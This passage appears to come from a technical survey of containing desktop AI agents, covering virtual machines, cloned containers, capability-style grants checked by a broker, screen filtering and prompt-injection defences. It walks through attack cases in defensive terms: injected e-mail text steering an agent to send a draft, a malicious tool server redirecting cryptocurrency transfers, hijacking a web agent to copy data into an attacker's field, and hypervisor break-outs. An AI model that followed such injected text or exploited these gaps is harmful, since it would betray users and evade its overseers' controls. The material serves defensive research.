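The hypervisor enforces the same boundary in both machines, but signing in adds the whole mailbox to G. Isolation limits where the agent can do damage, though its authority inside the machine is still ambient. Snapshots do not change this. Restoring one returns the guest's disk to an earlier state but does not recall messages the agent has sent.

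### A desktop made of virtual machines

Qubes OS, a Linux-based system first released in 2012, divides a person's whole desktop into virtual machines called qubes. Its *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* suggests around five qubes for a typical user, one for each area of life, such as work or banking, and rejects the idea of one per application. The hypervisor, Xen, runs directly on the hardware instead of inside an ordinary operating system. A privileged machine called dom0 manages the others and, by default, displays their windows together on one screen.

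Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* describes how a qube's windows reach the user's desktop. Each qube has its own X server, which draws into memory instead of onto a real screen. A program in the qube reports each new window to a partner program in dom0, which opens a matching window on the real desktop and displays the pixels from the qube's memory. Before mapping that memory, the system checks that it belongs to that qube, so a hostile qube cannot supply the address of another qube's memory. Dom0 also draws a coloured frame around each window and puts the qube's name in the title, to stop one qube from imitating another's password prompt.

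Dom0 passes keystrokes and mouse events to a qube only while one of that qube's windows has the focus. A program in a qube can still send input through XTEST, but the events reach only that qube's own X server.

To copy text between qubes, the user copies it normally, then presses Ctrl+Shift+C to move it to a global clipboard in dom0. The user then focuses the destination window and presses Ctrl+Shift+V, and dom0 passes the text to that qube. Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* explains that this second step empties the global clipboard, so no other qube can read the text afterwards. An agent inside a qube cannot imitate the user's request to paste, because dom0 catches the shortcuts before they reach any qube and the agent's own keystrokes never leave its qube. In the EROS window system, an agent with the power to send input could have imitated that request.

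The method depends on the user pasting into the right window. By default, the desktop gives focus to new windows, so a malicious qube could open one just before the user presses Ctrl+Shift+V and receive a password meant for another qube. Users can turn this setting off, but the developers have not confirmed that this prevents every such theft.

Qubes does little to restrict programs within a qube. In most qubes, any program running as the user can become the administrator without a password. Qubes OS's *Passwordless root access in qubes* explains that an attacker would gain little from doing so, because the ordinary account can already reach all the user's data in that qube. The developers apply the same principle to flaws in Xen. In Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026), they decided that one flaw did not affect the system's security because it weakened only isolation inside a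 virtual machine, which Qubes does not rely on.

For the spreadsheet and the e-mail, a Qubes user could put the mail program and the agent in one qube, and the password manager and the chat in two others. The agent could then not read the password manager or the chat, but it could still send the draft. An agent that operated windows from several qubes would need access to the machine that displays them, normally dom0. From there it could reach all the user's data and the tools that manage every qube, which would defeat the purpose of using separate qubes.

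### A separate desktop for each attempt

Qubes also offers disposable qubes, which it deletes when they shut down. They suit tasks that can start from an empty machine, but many tasks depend on open windows, half-written documents and existing sessions. An agent may also need to try several approaches from the same starting point, and copying a full virtual machine for each one is slow.

TClone, the system built by Huang and colleagues, copies a live desktop into sibling containers, called branches. Before the task starts, it records the current state and gives the agent a branch of its own, while the user continues in the original. The copying works as follows:

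1. TClone briefly freezes the original container and records its running programs, open files and internal connections.
2. It recreates those programs in a new container, with the same parent-child relations between them.
3. It lets the old and new programs share the same memory pages. When either side first writes to a page, the kernel makes a private copy for it. Files work similarly.
4. It restarts the original and saves the recorded state to disk in the background, so neither the user nor the agent has to wait.

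In TClone, each branch runs its own Wayland compositor, with its own windows, pointer and clipboard. TClone restores network connections between programs inside the branch but closes connections to outside servers, because a server could not safely treat two copies of a program as one. The agent can discard a failed branch, return to an earlier state or put a successful branch's results into the user's desktop.

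The developers compared TClone with virtual machines under KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, and with CRIU, a tool that saves a running container to disk and restores it. On a desktop PC with 32 GB of memory, TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Making 16 copies at once took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU. In tests with a desktop agent on OSWorld, whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with KVM, and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. The gain was smaller because the agent also spends time waiting for its model.

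These figures measure speed, and Huang and colleagues report no test in which an agent tried to break out of a branch. TClone copies faster than KVM, but its containers share the host's kernel, so the boundary around them is weaker than a virtual machine's. TClone cannot undo effects outside the container, such as a sent e-mail or an online payment. Huang and colleagues propose restricting a branch's network access, delaying outside actions or asking for approval before they take effect.

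The same paper measures how much authority desktop agents leave unused. An unrestricted Linux machine offered programs more than 400 system calls (requests to the kernel) and over 100,000 files. In the OSWorld tasks examined, people and agents used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. TClone therefore lists what each application uses while a person operates it, then restricts the agent's branch to that list. The agent has no part in writing the list. But agents also run scripts that people do not, so the list is incomplete. Restricting files and system calls also can't reliably stop the e-mail from going out, because saving a draft on the server and sending it can involve the same ones.

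### Unexpected paths and broken boundaries

The best argument for a virtual machine is that its designer needs to know little about the applications inside it. A hypervisor can contain an agent without identifying the Send button or listing the ways to delete a file, and it works just as well for an application that publishes no accessibility tree. If the agent deletes files through a macro, a terminal or a forgotten keyboard shortcut, those files are still the guest's. A broker that checks only clicks could miss all three methods.

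A separate virtual machine suits agents that combine graphical work with programming. In *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), researchers at Alibaba gave agents up to 20 hours per attempt to study a running application and build their own version of it. The agents could use the graphical interface and write and run code. The researchers ran each attempt in a separate worker on a pool of virtual machines, to make the tasks reproducible and to keep differences between host machines from affecting the scores. They started every evaluation from a fresh instance so that nothing carried over from earlier runs. Some developers also build a separate computer into the agent itself. Lei, Kang and colleagues did this in *InfantAgent-Next* (2025), and their comparison with eleven other frameworks credits none of them with the same feature.

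The boundary is software, and software has flaws. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) announced newly disclosed Xen flaws, some of which affected the security of Qubes. The project considers a break-out very unlikely, but acknowledges that an attacker who managed one could gain control of the entire system. Products that run virtual machines inside an ordinary operating system carry a further risk, because anyone who compromises that system also controls the machines. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough for an agent skilled at finding software flaws. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached the systems of real organisations without a break-out, because their isolation was misconfigured.

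### Grants between machines

In the e-mail example, grants could allow a draft and refuse Send, which the virtual machine cannot do. The virtual machine would limit the damage if the broker misidentified a button or the agent found a way around the broker. The broker should run outside the virtual machine, because an agent that gained control of the guest could otherwise switch the broker off or change its rules.

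Qubes already checks some requests between machines in this way. Qubes OS's *RPC policies* describes a separate policy file for each operation, such as copying a file. Each line names a source, a destination and a decision to allow, deny or ask the user. Dom0 reads the lines from the top and applies the first that matches. In one example, work qubes can copy files to one another without a prompt but cannot copy them anywhere else. The operation corresponds to the verb of a grant, and the destination to its resource.

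A developer could use this mechanism to keep the agent and the mail account in separate qubes. The mail qube would offer one operation, saving text as a draft, and the policy would let the agent's qube call only that operation. The agent would have no Send button to click and no session with the mail server. But the policy would still specify the whole mail qube as the destination, so the program that saves drafts would have to check that the agent was replying to the one permitted message.

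## What does a grant contain, and how is it checked?

A Qubes policy can let an agent save drafts in the mail qube and do nothing else there, but it cannot limit the agent to one message. A grant limited to one message has to record more than an operation and a destination, and the broker needs an exact rule for comparing the grant with each request.

### The fields of a grant

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks tool calls, structured requests in which an agent names a function and supplies its arguments. It was not built for desktops, but its grants are unusually detailed. In one example, a grant to send money from a bank account allows one call and lasts 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a grant to read the balance, and AgentCap rejects the payment if the recipient comes only from material that a stranger could have written.

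A grant for a desktop agent could use similar fields:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The agent and session that may use the grant | The agent answering this e-mail |
| Verb | The kind of operation | Activate |
| Resource | What the operation may affect | The Reply button for one message |
| Limits on arguments | Which values the agent may supply | For set text, at most 2,000 characters |
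| Number of uses | How often the grant works | Once |
| Expiry | When it stops working | After 20 minutes |
| Passing on | Whether the holder may give it to another agent | No |

A grant that names only a verb and a resource does not limit how many times or for how long an agent can use it. Without a limit on uses, an agent that failed to notice the reply window opening could activate Reply twenty times and leave twenty drafts.

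Some designs also record a purpose. AgentCap makes the agent declare an intent, such as paying a bill. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which deals with agents that hand work to other agents, attaches a purpose and a set of permitted destinations for data. A declared purpose is weak evidence, because the model supplies it and a prompt injection can change it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this, and use the declaration only to stop an agent from obtaining a token for one purpose and using it for another.

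A grant can also depend on how the agent has behaved. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after each refused request or other anomaly. The grant to send money requires a score of at least 0.8. With the default settings, a single refusal therefore lowers the score to 0.56 and blocks all payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. Desktop agents often try things that do not work, so a threshold this strict would interrupt many legitimate tasks.

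### Verbs and resources for a desktop

No standard defines verbs and resources for desktop agents. The following verbs are only an illustration, chosen to fit the spreadsheet and e-mail task:

| Verb | What it allows | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the text or picture of something on the screen | Application, window or element |
| Set text | Replace the text in an editable field | Element |
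| Send keys | Deliver keystrokes | Window |
| Activate | Carry out what a control does | Element |
| Read clipboard | Read what the user or a program last copied | Clipboard |
| Open file | Open a file in a given application | File |

The resources could, for example, form a tree in which an application contains windows and a window contains elements such as buttons, text fields and cells. Files and the clipboard are outside this tree because applications share them.

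Send keys is much broader than set text or activate. Keystrokes in a mail window can write text, move to another message or, through a shortcut, send the draft. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem with Git, the version-control tool. Git's command line accepts so many options that an agent free to choose them can make Git run other programs. Agent libOS, a runtime system for long-running agents, therefore offers a fixed set of Git operations instead of arbitrary commands. A desktop broker could likewise offer set text and activate wherever possible, and reserve send keys for applications that support neither.

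The choice of verbs also determines which actions a user can permit separately. If the verb "write" covers both changing and deleting, a user who lets an agent move one appointment may also be letting it delete another on the same day.

Leaving out the resource weakens a grant even more. pkg.go.dev's *capability* (2026) documents a Go package in which a grant contains only a list of action names. On a desktop, a grant that listed "activate" would cover every button in every application. The package also permits every action if the developer attaches no grant.

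### How AC4A compares a request with what the agent holds

An agent's grants and its request may describe resources at different levels, such as a window and a button inside it, and the broker must still decide whether the grants cover the request. AC4A offers a general method for this, and it controls both agents that operate web pages and agents that call application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions that a service offers to other programs.

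Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, define a permission as an action paired with a description of resources. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, the levels might be year, month and day:

- `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for all events in June 2026.
- `Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29)` stands for the events on one day of that month.
- `Year(?)::Month(January)` stands for the events of every January, because the question mark is a wildcard that matches any value.

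A permission for one node of the tree covers everything below it. In a demonstration with Outlook Calendar, Sharma and Grossman gave an agent permission to read June 2026. AC4A then refused a request to read July. It also refused a request to create an event on 29 June, because permission to read does not include permission to create.

The application supplies two functions. One takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs. The other, called `resource_difference`, takes a needed resource and a held resource and returns whatever part of the need is still unmet. AC4A uses the second function to subtract each held permission in turn:

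```
for each action the request needs:
    remaining = {the resources needed for that action}
    for each resource h held for the same action:
        remaining = union of resource_difference(n, h)
                    over every n in remaining
    if remaining is not empty: refuse
allow
```

The result is reliable only if the subtraction is. Sharma and Grossman call the subtraction function sound if it returns only resources that were originally needed. This condition is too weak, because a function that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. AC4A would then allow any request as long as the agent held some permission for the same action, even an irrelevant one.

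The function instead has to keep everything that the held permission does not cover. Write *N* for the resources needed, *H* for those held and *R* for those the function returns. The check is safe if

*N* \ *H* ⊆ *R*

at every step, where *N* \ *H* means everything in *N* that is not in *H*. After subtracting *H*₁ to *H*ₖ, the remainder then still contains every needed resource that none of them covers. If the remainder is empty, the held permissions together cover the whole request.

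If a function rounds up the time a permission covers, treating 9:00 to 9:40 as lasting until 10:00, the agent can read an appointment at 9:45 that nobody allowed it to see. Sharma and Grossman nevertheless write that a function may overestimate what a permission covers, for instance by rounding like this, and that the algorithm remains sound even though its answer may depend on the order of the permissions. Underestimating coverage is safe, though it causes needless refusals. In their tic-tac-toe example, permission to read the only saved game does not satisfy a request to read all saved games.

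AC4A also relies on the function that works out what a call needs being correct. If a calendar's function lists only January for a call that reads to the middle of February, the agent sees two weeks more than it should. For web pages, someone has to write a file that maps parts of the page to resources and actions. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but they consider writing and maintaining these mappings AC4A's most serious practical limitation. A desktop broker would need similar mappings for spreadsheets, mail programs and everything else the agent uses.

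Inheritance down the tree can also grant too much. On a desktop, permission to activate anything in the mail window would include Send and any button added by a later update. AC4A cannot express "everything except Send", but Agent libOS can, because each of its entries can allow an operation, deny it or require the system to ask, and a denial overrides any permission. Listing only the permitted buttons is safer still, because the grant then excludes any new button.

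### Grants for the spreadsheet and the e-mail

AC4A's permissions have no expiry, no limit on uses and no conditions on arguments. Even a rule such as "check out only below 200 dollars" would need its own type of resource. A desktop broker can add these fields by discarding unsuitable grants before it does the subtraction. When agent *a* asks to perform verb *v* on resources *N*, let *L* be the set of unexpired grants that *a* holds for *v*, that have uses left and that accept the request's arguments. The broker allows the request only if

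*N* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*g*), taken over every grant *g* in *L*,

where *R*(*g*) is the set of resources that grant *g* covers.

Suppose the figure is in cell C14 of a spreadsheet called Costs, and the message is from Ana. One agent session holds the following grants. They expire after 20 minutes, and the agent cannot pass them on.

| Grant | Verb | Resource | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Cell C14 in the Costs window, with its row and column labels | None |
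| 2 | Observe | Ana's message in the mail window | None |
| 3 | Activate | The Reply button for Ana's message | One use |
| 4 | Observe | The body of the reply | None |
| 5 | Set text | The body of the reply | Ten uses, at most 2,000 characters each |

The broker cannot issue grants 4 and 5 at the start because the reply does not exist until the agent activates Reply. Agent libOS handles a similar case by giving a process a handle to each object the process creates. A desktop broker could likewise issue the two grants when the reply window opens.

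The broker would decide four sample requests as follows, using `App(?)` to mean every application on the desktop:

| Request | Resources needed | Held for the same verb | Left after subtraction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cell | C14 | C14 and its labels, the message, the reply's body | Nothing | Allow |
| Set the draft's text | The reply's body | The reply's body | Nothing | Allow |
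| Activate Send | The Send button | The Reply button, until its one use is spent | The Send button | Refuse |
| Capture the whole desktop | `App(?)` | C14 and its labels, the message, the reply's body | `App(?)` | Refuse |

The agent may read and write the body of the reply, but neither grant lets it activate Send, because the broker subtracts only grants for the same verb. The agent also can't use a keyboard shortcut to send the reply, because it has no grant to send keys.

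In the last row, "every application except one cell and two pieces of text" is hard to write as a list of tree nodes. The subtraction can instead return the whole need unchanged, which is safe because it underestimates what the grant covers. The broker then refuses the capture, since the screenshot would include the password manager and the chat. An agent that works from screenshots would see nothing unless the broker could send it a picture of only the permitted parts.

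All four decisions assume that the broker knows which element a request would affect. A call through AT-SPI identifies an object, but a click gives only a position. Even a button's name may be ambiguous. Many mail programs have a single Reply button that replies to whichever message is selected, so a grant for "Reply in the mail window" would let the agent reply to any message by selecting it first. The same problem arises on the web, where one calendar grid may show June or July, so AC4A's mapping reads the month from the page each time. A mapping for the mail program would similarly have to identify the selected message before the broker let the agent activate Reply.

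### Limits set at launch and checks at each operation

A broker can set limits when a program starts instead of examining every operation. AgentBound sets most of its limits this way. It controls MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) attaches a manifest to each server. The manifest lists what the server needs from a vocabulary of fewer than twenty entries, such as reading files, making outgoing network connections, capturing the screen or reading the clipboard. These entries name actions but not the particular resources they apply to. At launch, the user approves specific resources, such as one directory or one web address, and AgentBound starts the server in a container that provides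 only those. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run.

The vocabulary includes the screen and the clipboard, but Bühler and colleagues built detailed limits only for files, network addresses and environment variables (settings that programs receive from the system). The container can only grant or withhold access to a device such as a camera as a whole. For finer control of the clipboard, Bühler and colleagues suggest a trusted companion program outside the container, which would effectively be a broker.

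They also used language models to write manifests for 296 popular MCP servers, and asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results. Most developers did not answer, and the reported 80.9% accuracy corresponds to 17 accepted manifests out of the 21 that received a verdict. One developer objected that permission to read environment variables should cover only those the server uses. AgentBound applies that restriction at launch, when it asks the user to approve specific variables. Developers can also write fixed permissions into the manifest in advance, such as the address of the only service a server contacts.

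In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped a maps server that secretly contacted a different address. It did not stop a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the redirected transfer used a connection that the user had allowed. For the same reason, a container that let the agent save a draft would probably let it send one too. After a slower start, the container adds an average of only 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac.

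Agent libOS checks each operation as the agent attempts it:

1. It works out exactly which resource the request refers to, for example by resolving a file path to a single file.
2. It checks the agent's permissions, the limits of the current task, any approval required from the user and the remaining budget. All of these have to pass, so the user's approval cannot make up for a missing permission.
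3. It reserves one use of any permission that has a limited number, and records what it is about to do.
4. Immediately before acting, it checks again that the permissions and the target have not changed.
5. It records the outcome and marks the use as spent, or restores the use if it can establish that the action never started.

The repeated check in step 4 addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing old decisions, since a user might withdraw a permission while the agent is waiting for an approval. If a desktop broker followed this procedure and crashed just after activating Reply, it might not know whether the reply window had opened. Because step 3 reserved the grant's single use, the grant would remain used up, and the agent could not open a second draft by retrying automatically.

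Zhang tested Agent libOS with 33 scripted tasks. It carried out 119 operations, none of them unauthorised, and did not wrongly refuse any. A simple wrapper around the same tools carried out 29 operations, 20 of them unauthorised. Zhang wrote the scripts and deliberately kept the comparison systems simple, so the test shows that Agent libOS applies its rules consistently, but not how it compares with a serious competitor. A further 12 runs with a real language model were all safe and completed their tasks, though they all used the same model and a small set of prepared workflows.

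The checks apply only to operations that pass through Agent libOS. If the agent is allowed to run a shell or another native program, that program can do anything the user's account can do. When stronger isolation is needed, Zhang advises running such programs in a container or a small virtual machine.

### Names and handles

In the four sample checks, the agent names a resource, and the broker separately searches for a matching grant that authorizes its use. The grants therefore work as a permission list, although each entry is much narrower than the user's full powers.

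A strict capability both identifies an object and permits a specific action on it. When the reply window opens, the broker could give the agent a handle and record that the handle means "set the text of this field". The agent would then send the handle and the new text. It would have no handle for Send, so it couldn't press that button by naming it in a request.

Many designs use the word capability for a permission list. Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes a commercial broker that gives agents access to files, commands and desktop applications on a user's computer. The company writes that an agent can invoke an operation only by holding a reference to it, but also that the broker checks a request to write in a folder by looking for a matching stored grant. PORTICO, the coding-agent system described in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), comes closest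 to a strict capability. Its agents read and write files through opaque handles, and remembering a file's path doesn't give them access to it.

| Design | Where its developers used it | How it decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | APIs and web pages | Compares needed resources with active permissions | Permission list |
| Go package | Actions of a software agent | Looks for the action's name in a list | Permission list without resources |
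| Brightwave's broker | Users' computers | Looks for a stored grant that matches the request | Permission list |
| AgentBound | MCP servers | Builds a container from approved permissions | Permission list |
| Agent libOS | Long-running agents | Looks up the named resource among the process's permissions | Mostly a permission list |
| AgentCap | Tool calls | Checks a rule, then issues and verifies a signed token | Permission list that issues tokens |
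| PORTICO | Coding agents | Resolves a handle issued for the current task | Close to a strict capability |

An agent cannot forge an entry in a permission list because the broker keeps the list, but the broker must protect it and verify which agent is making a request. A system of handles must also ensure that a guessed handle does not work. X11 does not, because a client that guesses another window's ID can use it. PORTICO accepts a handle only if it issued that handle for the current task and has not withdrawn it. AgentCap signs its tokens so that its gateway can detect forged or altered ones. A stolen token would still have a valid signature, so AgentCap also ties each token to one agent and session.

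Delegation raises different problems. An agent may want a helper to do part of a task, and the helper should not end up with more power than the agent had. AgentCap compares the helper's token, marked with a prime, with the original:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The token specifies the action *a*, the resource *r*, the number of calls *b*, the expiry time *e* and the number of times *d* that an agent may still pass it on. An agent cannot change the resource when it passes the token on, so an agent that may observe the whole mail window cannot let a helper observe just one message. Agent libOS does allow narrower permissions. When Zhang switched off the rule that limits what a copied process receives, one of the 120 operations in the test was unauthorised.

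AgentCap's inequalities also compare each helper with the original agent separately, so by themselves they would not stop an agent with one remaining call from giving one call to each of two helpers. The broker has to count uses across all tokens derived from the same grant. Agent libOS does something similar with its budgets, charging each use to a process and all the processes above it.

A permission list can recreate the confused deputy problem. Suppose the user also asks the agent, in the same session, to finish a message to Ben and send it. The list now contains a grant to activate Send. If the broker identifies the button only as "Send in the draft window", text in Ana's e-mail could lead the agent to send Ana's draft under the grant meant for Ben's. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way, because the operating system checked each request against all of the compiler's authority. With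 a strict capability, the handle would refer to the Send button of Ben's draft, so the agent could not use it to send Ana's. The agent might still use the handle too early and send Ben an unfinished message.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes that when several parties have passed a task along, the agent should receive only the authority that all of them share. This prevents a caller from borrowing the agent's extra powers, but it also prevents legitimate uses of those powers, such as recording statistics, which Hardy's compiler had to do.

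AgentCap's tokens alone do not prevent prompt injection. If a policy allows payments, an injection can lead the agent to request a payment to a stranger, and AgentCap could issue a properly signed token for it. AgentCap therefore also checks where important arguments came from. No attack succeeded against a GPT-5.4 agent with AgentCap in one run of each of two standard tests, which had about 2,000 attacked tasks in total. The tests used all of AgentCap's checks together, so they do not show how much the tokens contributed. Checking an argument's source also works better for a recipient's address than for the body of a reply, because a reply to a stranger normally has to draw on the stranger's message.

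## How can a grant limit what the agent sees?

An agent that works from screenshots can do nothing if the broker refuses to capture the desktop. The broker can instead take a screenshot, remove whatever no grant covers, and give the agent the rest. This kind of partial access isn't possible for a click, which the broker can only allow or block.

A grant needs a separate verb for observation because a screenshot discloses things even if the agent never touches them. One screenshot of the example desktop shows the spreadsheet, the e-mail, the private chat and whatever the password manager is displaying. The harness sends each screenshot to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. A broker that checked only clicks and keystrokes would not prevent any of this disclosure.

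The broker should pass on everything on the screen that the agent's observe grants cover, and nothing else. If it passes on more, it discloses something private, and if it passes on less, the agent may fail at its task. This is difficult because the grants list cells and messages, while the screen is a grid of pixels.

### Windows, crops, masks and pruned trees

Capturing a single window requires the least knowledge. The compositor has a separate picture of each window before it combines them, so it can supply the mail window without the chat that partly covers it. The user only has to pick the window. But the agent also sees everything else in that window, including the list of other messages with their senders and first lines, and any alert the mail program draws there. Menus and dialogues are often separate windows, so the agent may open a menu and not see it. If the broker offers the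 agent a list of open windows to choose from, the chat's title may also reveal whom the user is talking to.

A grant can limit the agent's view to a rectangle cropped from a screenshot. Whoever sets the rectangle must know where the permitted content is at that moment. If the user scrolls a spreadsheet, for example, a different cell moves into the rectangle. A crop from a screenshot of the whole screen also includes anything that appears on top of that area, such as a notification quoting a new chat message.

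Masking covers the forbidden regions of the screen and shows the agent everything else. Someone must therefore know where all the sensitive content is or will appear, because the agent can see anything that wasn't listed, such as a new notification.

Pruning removes elements from the accessibility tree before the agent reads it. The broker can select elements by role and name instead of position, so overlapping windows don't affect the selection. But the same information often appears in several elements, so removing one may not hide it. A spreadsheet repeats the selected cell's contents in the formula bar, and a mail program may put the sender, subject and first line of a message into the name of one list entry. If the agent also receives an unfiltered screenshot, it can still see any pruned content that is visible on screen.

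| Filter | Who must know what | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Single window | The user, which window the task needs | Other content in that window; its title |
| Crop | The broker, where the permitted content is now | Scrolled content; pop-ups and notifications on top |
| Mask | The author of the rules, where all sensitive content is | Anything the rules do not mention |
| Pruned tree | The author of the rules, which elements are sensitive | Copies of the same text in other elements |

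### How AC4A covers parts of a web page

AC4A, the system that compares needed and held permissions by subtraction, applies the same check to what a browser agent can see. A browser represents a page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). A selector is a pattern that picks out elements of this tree, for example every button with a certain label. AC4A's mapping file for a page links selectors to resources and, separately, to actions. Sharma and Grossman published the one they wrote for Outlook Calendar:

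| Part of the page | Action needed | Resource needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar grid | Read | Every day of the month on display |
| "New event" button | Create | Every year |
| "Save" button | Write | The day entered as the event's start date |

AC4A applies the file as follows:

1. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A matches the selectors against the current DOM.
2. It works out which permissions each matching element needs, reading values such as the month from the page.
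3. It subtracts the permissions that the agent holds.
4. If any need remains, it covers the element with a dark box marked with a cross.
5. It repeats the process whenever the DOM or the agent's permissions change.

An agent that may read only June therefore finds the grid covered when the calendar moves to July.

The mapping also determines how narrow a useful grant can be. In the Outlook file, the grid requires permission for a whole month, so an agent that may read only 29 June would see no calendar. The "New event" button requires permission to create events in every year, so a user who wants the agent to add one event on one day has to grant all of that or find someone to write a finer mapping.

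An element that matches no selector needs no permission and stays visible. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because most elements of a page, such as headings and logos, contain nothing worth protecting, and mapping thousands of them would be impractical. However, a broken selector then exposes content instead of hiding it. The selector for Outlook's "New event" button matches those English words, so if the user switched Outlook to French, it would probably match nothing and leave the button open to an agent with no permissions. A desktop broker could reduce this risk by hiding every window that no grant covers, so that unmapped elements stay visible only inside permitted windows.

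The boxes work for an agent that looks at pixels, like the one in the prototype. The covered text normally remains in the DOM, so the broker would also have to remove the text for an agent that reads the page's structure.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system in two case studies. The simpler one is a tic-tac-toe game in which the agent may play freely but needs permission to see the history of earlier games. If the agent has no permissions, a box covers the history. Read permission uncovers the history but not the Delete buttons, and write permission uncovers those too.

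The other case study is the flight booking with Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Expedia's search area stayed covered until the user granted permission to read flights. Pop-ups offering rental cars stayed covered even then, because the permission did not include them. The agent needed the user's permission to create a specific booking, and a separate grant to see the credit card details.

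The case studies show that one set of permissions can control both a program's function calls and the elements of its web page. They also show that a filter can handle a pop-up that someone has mapped. But Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. They tested no attacks and did not measure how often the mappings covered too much or too little.

### Applications without a DOM

A native spreadsheet or mail program has no DOM, and the nearest equivalent is its accessibility tree. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a Windows prototype that reads this tree through UI Automation, Microsoft's counterpart to AT-SPI, and gives the agent a compact list of elements. Each entry has an identifier, role, name, value and screen rectangle. The prototype can also query Windows for the element at a given point.

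A broker could use the same information for access control. A rule would identify elements by role, name and place in the tree instead of by selector, and the broker would use the rectangle to determine where to paint. Thota built LUMOS to reduce agents' dependence on screenshots, not to restrict agents. The paper proposes experiments but reports no results.

Three other parts of AC4A's method would have to change. A broker usually cannot insert a dark box into another program's window, so it would have to draw the box on its own copy of the screenshot. This is an improvement because the user's view stays normal. The tree and the screenshot would also have to come from the same moment. If the spreadsheet scrolled between reading the tree and capturing the screenshot, the box would cover the wrong rows. The broker should therefore read the tree again after the capture and discard the screenshot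 if anything had moved. Finally, if a program publishes no usable tree, the broker should hide the whole window.

Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) warn in *TACTILE* that real applications often publish accessibility trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. An agent may need text recognition or a picture of the screen to use drawing canvases, remote desktops and buttons that consist only of an image. Their open-source tools, which work best on macOS, combine the tree, text recognition and pictures. OpenAI's agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks within 100 steps with the tools, compared with 41.1% without them. Where the trees were poor, it completed 33.3% with the tools and 27.8% without them.

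These tests measured usefulness, not protection, and a broker needs better trees than an agent does. If a tree is wrong about a button, the agent can look again and retry, but retrying doesn't help when the tree gives the broker the wrong location for the chat, because the agent has already seen the chat.

In the spreadsheet and e-mail task, the broker could read cell C14 and its labels from the tree and send them as text, so it might not need to send a picture of the spreadsheet. For the mail program, it could capture the window and paint over everything except Ana's message and the controls the agent may use.

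### Filtering by who wrote the content

Unlike AC4A, most 2026 research on filtering web pages aims to hide or isolate text written by strangers so that it can't steer the agent. On the example desktop, such a filter might hide Ana's message, which the agent needs, and show the user's own passwords, which the agent must not see. The filter therefore cannot replace an observe grant, though both require a way to tell the parts of the screen apart.

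In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the site's owner labels the regions that may contain strangers' text, and the agent sees placeholders such as "review" in their place. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took 15 to 30 selectors per site. For sites without labels, a language model writes the selectors from a copy of the page with all the text removed, so an attacker's words cannot mislead it. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, counting every group that either it or the human labellers marked as untrusted.

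*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) also takes the user's task into account, which brings its filter closer to a grant. One model receives only the task and selects whose content it requires: the site's developers, its users, sellers it hosts or outside parties. Another model infers who wrote each element, starting at the top of the page's tree. It uses clues such as a "Reviews" heading before it processes the text underneath, and an element can never receive more trust than the one that contains it. Prismata then removes content the task does not need from the accessibility tree and makes any needed content from strangers read-only. It filters a captured copy of the page before every action, so the agent cannot see anything that appears after the capture until the next round. In the main tests, the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Prismata filters only text,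 not screenshots.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, relies on web semantics, the rules by which a browser decides what an element can do from its type and origin. A link can open another page, for instance, while a plain paragraph can do nothing, whatever it says. His system, INTACT, works in several stages:

1. It records which program on the page created or changed each element, and which company's site that program came from.
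2. It combines this with the DOM and the accessibility tree into one record per element, which also lists what the element can do.
3. It divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and a language model picks the chunk that best suits the task.
4. It shows the model that chunk one element at a time, with the user's request and a log of the operations chosen so far, but without any other element's text.
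5. It carries out an operation only if the element supports it, and asks the user first if another company created or changed the element.

The record in the first stage matters because browsers attribute everything a program writes into a page to the page's owner. On 1,270 real websites, this standard method missed 58.7% of the elements other companies had created or changed.

Iqbal then inserted attacks into 1,091 of the pages and told the model to behave as if an attacker had already persuaded it. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a request for the user's consent, and none got further. Half of the attacks were instructions to type information from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's field. The conventional planner copied the information in 345 of these 546 cases. INTACT never copied it, because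 the call that decided what to type did not receive that information.

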